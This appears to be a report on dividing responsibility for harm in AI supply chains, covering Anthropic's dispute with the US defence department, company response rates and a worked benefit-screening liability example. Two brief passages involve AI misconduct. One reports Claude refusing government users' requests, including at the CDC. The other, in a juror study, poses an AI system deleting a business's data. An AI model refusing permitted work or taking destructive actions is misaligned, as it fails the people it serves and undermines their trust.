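On the same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) argues that the company is probably contributing substantially to violations of international law. These are campaigners' allegations, and the Dutch authority has not ruled on them. But under the UN standards, ignoring the warnings could move Microsoft from being linked to violations to contributing to them. Microsoft would have to show that its new checks cover existing contracts as well as future ones.

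### Anthropic and the US defence department

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions of Claude through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

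The contract allowed many uses, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person's decision. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the department used the model.

Anthropic based its case on what it knew about its own product. Nobody had exposed an abuse, but Anthropic told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

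In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. Anthropic replied publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do.

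When the deadline arrived on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company at all. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers later gave a narrower account in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

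Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts because the department relied on two laws. The courts disagreed:

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all claims | The department won, by two votes to one |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential |
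| Was there a security risk? | No real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model | Yes, because the department could not be sure Claude would work as needed |

The California judge, Rita Lin, who is also hearing the *Mobley* case, accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers but found that it had gone much further. The other ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relied partly on cases where Claude had refused government users' requests. It also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic says it never objected to a particular operation. Judge Lin examined one of the refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

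Karen Henderson, the appeals judge who dissented, had called the department's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had overturned similar rulings in favour of the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

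For now, the appeals court's decision lets the department keep Claude out of its supply chain. The government has sent mixed signals. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite remarks by the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Judge Lin noted that officials were meanwhile discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

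There is no public evidence that the refusal prevented any surveillance or killing. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and in January he had ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". The department will probably do the same work with a different model. Anthropic did avoid supplying the model for that work, and it brought the limits into public debate.

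### How often do companies answer allegations?

Four well-known cases are weak evidence of ordinary practice. The best broader record is in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accusations and actions* (2024). The Centre collects reports of abuse published by journalists and civil society groups, and invites the companies involved to respond. From January 2013 to December 2023 it sent over 700 invitations to more than 300 technology companies.

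The companies answered 48% of the invitations, a lower rate than companies in clothing, natural resources or food. The rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023, although the Centre contacted more companies over that time. Companies answered 43% of the allegations about conflict zones, where the harm can be most severe. Apple received 13 invitations and Telegram received 11, and neither replied to any of them.

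Companies with a human rights policy answered letters 62% of the time, while those with no such policy, code of conduct or transparency report answered 36% of the time. Having a policy may help by making someone responsible for replying. But it is just as likely that companies that already care about their reputation both write policies and answer letters.

The response rate does not measure whether anyone was better off, because a company can answer with a denial or fix a problem without replying. The Centre did not set out to prove the allegations, and it counts only published ones, so it probably misses many abuses in places with few journalists. The trend since 2023 is unclear, but in 2025 only two of 11 large technology companies responded to a report on harm to women and other groups before it was published, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech companies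 respond to allegations of gender-based harm*.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who raised the problem | Could the customer go elsewhere? | Did a state hit back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Myanmar | Local groups, journalists and UN investigators | Only partly, because no rival had the same reach | The new military government blocked Facebook in 2021 |
| Facial recognition | Researchers and civil liberties groups | Yes | Not publicly |
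| Microsoft in Israel | Journalists | Yes, reportedly to Amazon | Not publicly |
| Anthropic in the US | The company itself | Yes | Yes |

In three of the cases, outsiders found the problem, partly because a cloud company often cannot see what a customer stores. But Facebook could see the posts and had received warnings for years. Suppliers therefore need people outside the company who can find and report abuse, and those people need protection. Microsoft's new channels for employees may help if the company acts on what they report.

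Cutting off a customer had the most effect where the supplier was hard to replace. Myanmar's army could not easily rebuild an audience of 12 million on another site, while police forces and intelligence agencies had other suppliers. Refusing service ends the company's own contribution to the harm, but it does little to protect people unless the main suppliers all refuse.

A state customer can also retaliate in ways that a clothing factory cannot, such as cancelling unrelated contracts, frightening off other customers or passing a law. Anthropic presented evidence that the label might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A small company might not survive such a loss, or might give in before reaching court. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes other American firms to punishment if they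 refuse the Pentagon's demands.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry goes beyond one company. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A cautious supplier might respond by writing fewer limits into its contracts.

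### Should a private company restrict an elected government?

Voters can remove a government and courts can review what it does, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. If those managers can decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, they hold a power that the public never gave them, and they may use it badly or to improve their image. Ruggie feared something similar about companies that take over the work of governments.

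Thayer (2026) also raises a practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer argues that a vendor which keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain, because a commander cannot safely rely on a tool if its maker might dispute the meaning of a contract during a battle.

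The UN Guiding Principles give companies a reason to set limits on customers' conduct. Under Principle 11, the responsibility to respect human rights exists whether or not a state meets its own duties, and it goes beyond obeying national law. Checking that a use is lawful is therefore not enough, because a government can legalise abusive surveillance. If national law conflicts with international human rights, Principle 23 asks companies to look for ways to honour those rights as far as they can. Refusing to sell something is usually legal and leaves the government free to act. Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the May hearing, when he said the government could simply not buy the model (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

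The democratic objection to suppliers limiting how governments use their products is weak where the people at risk cannot vote. Myanmar barred most Rohingya from voting in its 2015 election, and Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections. The objection is stronger when a supplier limits surveillance of Americans, who can elect a Congress to forbid that surveillance. But even American voters cannot judge a secret programme, and a supplier may know about a technical fault that lawmakers do not.

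The Guiding Principles do not support every restriction. They justify a company in refusing to take part in serious harm to people's rights, which is different from using a contract to influence foreign policy. A limit is also much easier to defend if the customer knows about it before signing and can plan around it. The two limits that Anthropic kept meet this test fairly well, but secretly disabling a customer's weapon during a war would not.

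Punishing a supplier for setting such a limit is harder to reconcile with the Guiding Principles than declining to buy from it. Under Principle 6, states should promote respect for human rights among the companies they do business with, and threatening those companies undermines that respect. But the Principles cannot stop a government from doing this, and a contract binds only the company that wrote it. A law against mass surveillance would apply to every supplier and to the agencies, and voters could change it.

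## Which rule for dividing responsibility works best?

No single rule works best, because preventing harm and paying for it are different problems. Several companies can each have a full duty to prevent the same harm, but they have to share the cost of repairing it. The best arrangement is probably to let injured people claim their whole loss from any company that contributed to it, and have the contributors then divide the cost among themselves. A hypothetical case shows where each of the simpler rules fails, though they have able defenders.

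### The problem of many hands

When many people help to produce a result, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which is known as the "many hands" problem. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that AI makes it worse, because companies now keep control of their own components and rent them to one another as services. A company usually knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps which ones those companies deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". For example, *Position is Power* (2025) points out that when several companies add standing instructions to the same language model, each can see only its own.

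*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company updates a model that transcribes doctors' speech. The new version is better overall but worse at some medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The errors enter patients' records, which another company's model uses to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors then respond too slowly to some patients. The speech company may never learn that it played a part, and the sepsis company may not know that the speech company exists.

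*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI. Most accepted that AI could do harm but saw preventing it as someone else's job. One, who had built a translation system, thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but it does show how harm can go unprevented when everyone expects someone else to prevent it.

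### Five rules and their premises

1. **The last actor answers.** The deployer pays, because it made the decision that hurt someone. The translation engineer took this view. Data protection law also leans this way, since it probably treats the customer of an AI service as the party mainly responsible, according to Cobbe and colleagues.
2. **Shares follow contribution.** Each company pays for the part of the harm that its own conduct produced. Colorado adopted a version in 2026 for discrimination by automated decision systems, dividing liability between developers and deployers by their relative fault, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a broader test that also considers each company's knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.
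3. **Shares follow capacity.** Those with the most power to change things owe the most. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young is the best-known source for this idea, and Wood's argument about leverage is a close relative.
4. **The cheapest preventer answers.** Liability should fall on whoever could have reduced the harm at the lowest cost, because its purpose is to reduce harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this test, which it takes from the economist Steven Shavell, to AI supply chains.
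5. **Everyone liable answers to the victim in full.** This is joint and several liability, which the EU already applies to defective products. The premise is that the victim should not bear the risk that one of the companies cannot pay.

### A city that screens benefit claims

A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a modifier fine-tunes it on a city's past benefit cases. The city uses the fine-tuned model to screen 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and stops payment on every claim the model flags.

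The system catches 1,600 fraudulent claims, which is 80% of the fraud. It also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 honest claims, or 5%, so about 75% of its 6,500 flags are wrong. The city restores the payments when people complain, but by then each wrongly flagged claimant has lost €1,000 in late fees and interest. Their total loss is €4.9 million.

Either the city or the modifier could have prevented most of this. The city could have had officials review each flag before stopping the payment, at €40 a flag. Suppose they would have caught 90% of the mistakes. The modifier could have spent €50,000 testing the model on old cases. Suppose this would have let the modifier cut wrong flags from 5% of honest claims to 2% without missing more fraud.

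| Precaution | Cost | Honest claimants who lose money |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 4,900 |
| The modifier tests | €50,000 | 1,960 |
| The city reviews | €260,000 | 490 |
| Both | €192,400 | 196 |

Taking both precautions costs less than review alone, because a better model gives the officials only 3,560 flags to check.

Under the UN standards, the developer is at first linked to the harm but has not contributed to it, because it tested its model, published the limitations and had no reason to expect this fault.

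### Who pays under each rule

If the last actor answers, the city pays the whole €4.9 million.

Dividing the loss by contribution is harder because the two failures overlap. Review alone would have spared 4,410 people and testing alone 2,940, but the two together would have spared only 4,704. One reasonable method, known as the Shapley value, is to count each precaution as if it came first, then as if it came second, and take the average:

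- Review spares 4,410 people if it comes first and 1,764 if it follows the test, an average of 3,087.
- Testing spares 2,940 people if it comes first and 294 if it is added to review, an average of 1,617.

The city's share is then 3,087 out of 4,704, or about 66%, so it pays €3.22 million. The modifier's share is about 34%, so it pays €1.68 million.

Dividing the loss by capacity requires choosing a measure of capacity. Suppose the measure is annual income, and the developer has €10 billion, the city €1 billion and the modifier €5 million. The developer pays €4.45 million and the city €450,000. The modifier pays about €2,200, even though it skipped a test that would have spared thousands of people.

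The modifier can prevent the harm most cheaply, since testing costs about €17 for each person spared and review costs about €59. As the cheapest preventer, it owes all €4.9 million, nearly a year of its income.

Under joint and several liability, each claimant can demand the full €1,000 from either the city or the modifier. Most would probably choose the city, which could then recover €1.68 million from the modifier. Nobody can claim from the developer, because it is not at fault.

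### Changing one fact at a time

Each of these changes starts from the original case:

- **The developer was warned.** Another customer had told it that the model mistook irregular earnings for fraud after training on benefit records. The developer told nobody. A warning would have led the modifier to make the same correction as a test.
- **The model is open-weight.** The modifier downloaded it and has no contact with the developer.
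- **The modifier is bankrupt** and can pay nothing.
- **The city hid its purpose.** It told the modifier that it wanted to find claimants with missing documents so that staff could phone them. A wrong flag would then have cost only a phone call, so the modifier reasonably skipped the expensive test.

The table shows who bears the loss, in millions of euros.

| Rule | Original case | Developer was warned | Open-weight model | Modifier is bankrupt | City hid its purpose |
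|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last actor | City 4.90 | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Contribution | City 3.22, modifier 1.68 | City 2.76, modifier 1.07, developer 1.07 | No change | City 3.22, claimants 1.68 | City 4.90 |
| Capacity, by income | Developer 4.45, city 0.45 | No change | No change | Almost no change | No change |
| Cheapest preventer | Modifier 4.90 | Developer 4.90 | No change | Claimants 4.90 | City 4.90 |
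| Joint and several | City or modifier pays 4.90, then they settle as for contribution | Any of the three pays 4.90, then they settle | No change | City 4.90 | City 4.90 |

Under the contribution rule, the warning lowers the city's share from 66% to 56%, although the city behaved no better, because another careless company now shares the blame. The warning also changes which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply, since passing it on costs almost nothing.

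Income and leverage are different kinds of capacity. If the developer publishes the model openly, none of the sums change and it is as rich as before, but it can no longer correct the modifier's copy or cut off the city. A rule based on the developer's current leverage would excuse it from responsibility.

Bankruptcy hurts the claimants most. If the companies pay only for their own contributions, each claimant receives about €656 of the €1,000. If only the company that could have prevented the harm most cheaply owes anything, each claimant receives nothing.

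When the city lies, most of the rules rightly make it bear the cost, but under the capacity rule the developer still pays €4.45 million for a deception it knew nothing about. Colorado's law addresses this by making a developer liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. But the law would probably not apply to this city because, according to DLA Piper, it excludes fraud prevention. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the detailed rules in time (Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*).

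### Should the last actor carry everything?

Making the city pay for mistakes has several advantages. The claimants know whom to ask, the city is unlikely to disappear, and only the city can restart their payments. A city that expects to pay for every mistake also has a reason to hire reviewers. The rule may lead to good precautions further up the chain too, since the city would have a reason to pay the modifier €50,000 for a test that would save it €117,600 in reviews.

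That argument holds only if the deployer knows which test to ask for and can insist on it. Cobbe and colleagues describe a market where large providers offer standard take-it-or-leave-it contracts and disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services.

They also objected to the draft of the EU's AI Act because it could have made a customer responsible for how another company had trained a model. The customer could not have met that duty but might have pretended to, while the company that trained the model escaped responsibility. The final Act does give developers their own duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same imbalance inside organisations, where the person who approves the last step risks liability but the designer of the faulty part does not.

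The remedy also depends on whether the last actor can pay for it. If a small lender had used the system instead of a city, the lender might have closed the next day.

### Can anyone measure contribution?

The most intuitive idea of fairness is that each party pays for its own part in a harm. This rule also encourages every company to be careful, since each carries some of the risk. But the percentages in the city's case can be calculated only because the case stipulates what each precaution would have achieved. In a real dispute, the companies hold most of the evidence, and each party's share depends on what counts as proper care. For example, if proper care required the city to be certain of fraud before stopping any payment, its share rises from 66% to 70%.

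*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests a practical rule borrowed from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste. Each company would be liable for a share, and a company that thought its share should be different would have to prove it. Claimants would not need to reconstruct what happened inside three organisations. Modifiers would have a good incentive to keep their test results, because those that did would be in a better position than those that kept nothing. A large company with many lawyers might still prove its case more easily than a small one.

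People who assess fault can also lose track of who was at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one where an AI system deleted a business's data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it, and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

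About 36% of participants had blamed the AI system in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 answers that did so, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Part of this shift was arithmetic, because everyone else's share grows when one party drops out. But in 26 of 95 answers, the victim's or user's share grew more than proportionally.

This can cost victims money. One participant raised the victim's fault from 10% to 25%. In most legal systems that reduce compensation by the victim's own share of fault, someone who lost €100,000 would then receive €75,000 instead of €90,000. A benefit claimant who had forgotten to sign a form could have their compensation reduced in the same way. Unlike jurors, the participants did not hear evidence or argue with one another, so the size of the effect in court is uncertain.

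### Should the most powerful company pay?

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, began with the example of clothing made in sweatshops. She accepted that a factory owner who breaks labour law deserves blame and punishment. But brands, exporters and shoppers, usually without breaking any rule, also take part in a system that keeps producing such factories, and nobody can trace a worker's injury to one shopper's purchase.

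For these cases she proposed a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions help to produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. Their shares of it vary, and an important factor is their power to influence the outcome.

Young meant this model to work alongside liability. She thought it pointless to seek compensation in proportion to contributions that nobody can trace. Billing the developer €4.45 million because it is rich therefore misuses her idea. Under her model, the developer would be responsible for using its position to change how cities screen claims, for example by publishing typical error rates and working with other developers to discourage automatic stoppages.

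Some critics think the model makes it too easy to avoid blame. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that it plays down the culpability of American voters who re-elected President George W. Bush during the Iraq war. A city could likewise say that the whole industry shares responsibility and ignore its own choice to skip the reviews. Young would answer that the city can share responsibility for reform and still owe compensation for its own conduct.

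### Why not charge the cheapest preventer?

Looking for the cheapest precaution is useful, because society gains when someone spends €50,000 to avoid a loss of €2.94 million, but a court should not hold only one company liable. If the modifier alone were liable, the city would have no financial reason to hire reviewers, and even after a good test 1,960 honest people would lose money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues more generally that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the law does not hold liable will probably do too little.

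The modifier could pay the city to carry out the reviews, spending €142,400 to avoid €1.76 million in liability. This might work between two companies that know each other, but a modifier with 50 customers would need 50 such agreements, and the city might still refuse to change its procedures.

The test works better for deciding which precautions to expect from each party than for deciding who pays. It suggests that the developer should pass on warnings, the modifier should test and the city should review.

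### Why should one company pay for another's fault?

Joint and several liability gives claimants the best chance of being paid, but companies can fairly object to it. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a victim who is 1% at fault loses $100,000. One defendant is also 1% at fault and has plenty of money, and another is 98% at fault and has much less. The victim can collect $99,000 from the defendant that was only 1% at fault. A developer that feared this outcome might refuse to serve cities.

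When a company cannot pay, someone has to bear the loss, and it is fairer for that to be a company that contributed a little to the harm than a claimant who did nothing wrong. The company can also choose its partners and buy insurance, while a benefit claimant cannot choose the city's suppliers. A city that might have to pay the modifier's share has a good reason to check that the modifier is insured.

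Some American states soften the rule by applying it only to a defendant with more than about half of the fault. In the case with the warned developer, only the city, at 56%, would then be liable for the full damages. The claimants could count on a city to pay in full, but not on the small lender if it were the deployer.

Another way to soften the rule is to divide a bankrupt company's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. Nguyen and colleagues describe an American case in which defendants with shares of 10% and 40% ended up with 20% and 80%. If the developer had been warned and the modifier were bankrupt, the city would pay 72% and the developer 28%.

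OHCHR's objection to making a willing contributor pay everyone's share is serious in a purely voluntary system, where the other contributors could deny their part. It is weaker where a court can order them to reimburse the company that paid.

Jurors might also adjust their findings of fault to avoid a harsh rule. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by telling some participants about such rules and showing them what each party would have to pay. The participants rarely moved a party across the line that triggered full liability. They conclude that courts could make an exception for generative AI and hold those who deploy or use it without reasonable care jointly and severally liable.

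### Why prevention and repair need different rules

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: preventing it, stopping it, correcting its effects and compensating for it. The organizations involved differ in which of these they can do. Only the city can restart a claimant's payments, and the modifier is best placed to correct its model, but compensation is equally useful to the claimant whoever pays it.

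Several companies can therefore each hold the full duty to prevent the same harm. BSR gives the example of a chatbot that produces hate speech. Stopping the hate speech may require new filters, more fine-tuning and cleaner training data, and a different company usually does each of these. In the city's case, the modifier's test does not reduce the city's duty to review, because review would spare another 1,764 people. The modifier also cannot skip the test by assuming that officials will catch its mistakes.

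Compensation, unlike prevention, is a fixed amount to divide. A claimant who lost €1,000 should receive €1,000 once, so if the city pays more, the modifier pays less. Companies that divide prevention in the same way will each do only part of what they should.

A combined rule could use each of the simple ones where it works:

1. Each company takes the precautions that are reasonable for it, and companies with more capacity do more.
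2. The deployer stops the harm, handles complaints and pays the claimants first.
3. If the deployer cannot or will not pay, the claimants can demand the full amount from any other company that contributed.
4. The contributors then settle according to their contributions. A company that thinks its share is too large has to prove it.
5. The remaining contributors divide a bankrupt company's share in proportion to their own.
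6. A company that is only linked to the harm pays nothing, but still has to use its leverage.

In the original case, the city would pay 4,900 people €1,000 each and then claim €1.68 million from the modifier. The developer would pay nothing but would be expected to press the city and the modifier to change the system.

Under the combined rule, as under the contribution rule, the companies might spend years arguing about percentages, but claimants would not have to wait for the result. Contracts could settle much of the argument in advance, as long as they did not let a careless company pass its whole share to a weaker one. Colorado's law voids clauses that protect a company from liability for its own part in discrimination.

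It also fails if every contributor is bankrupt. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* mentions the American fund for vaccine injuries, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. AI companies could pay into a similar fund for people who cannot collect from anyone. If every company paid the same rate, careful companies would subsidize careless ones, so the fund would need to charge more to companies with a record of harm and recover what it could from those responsible.
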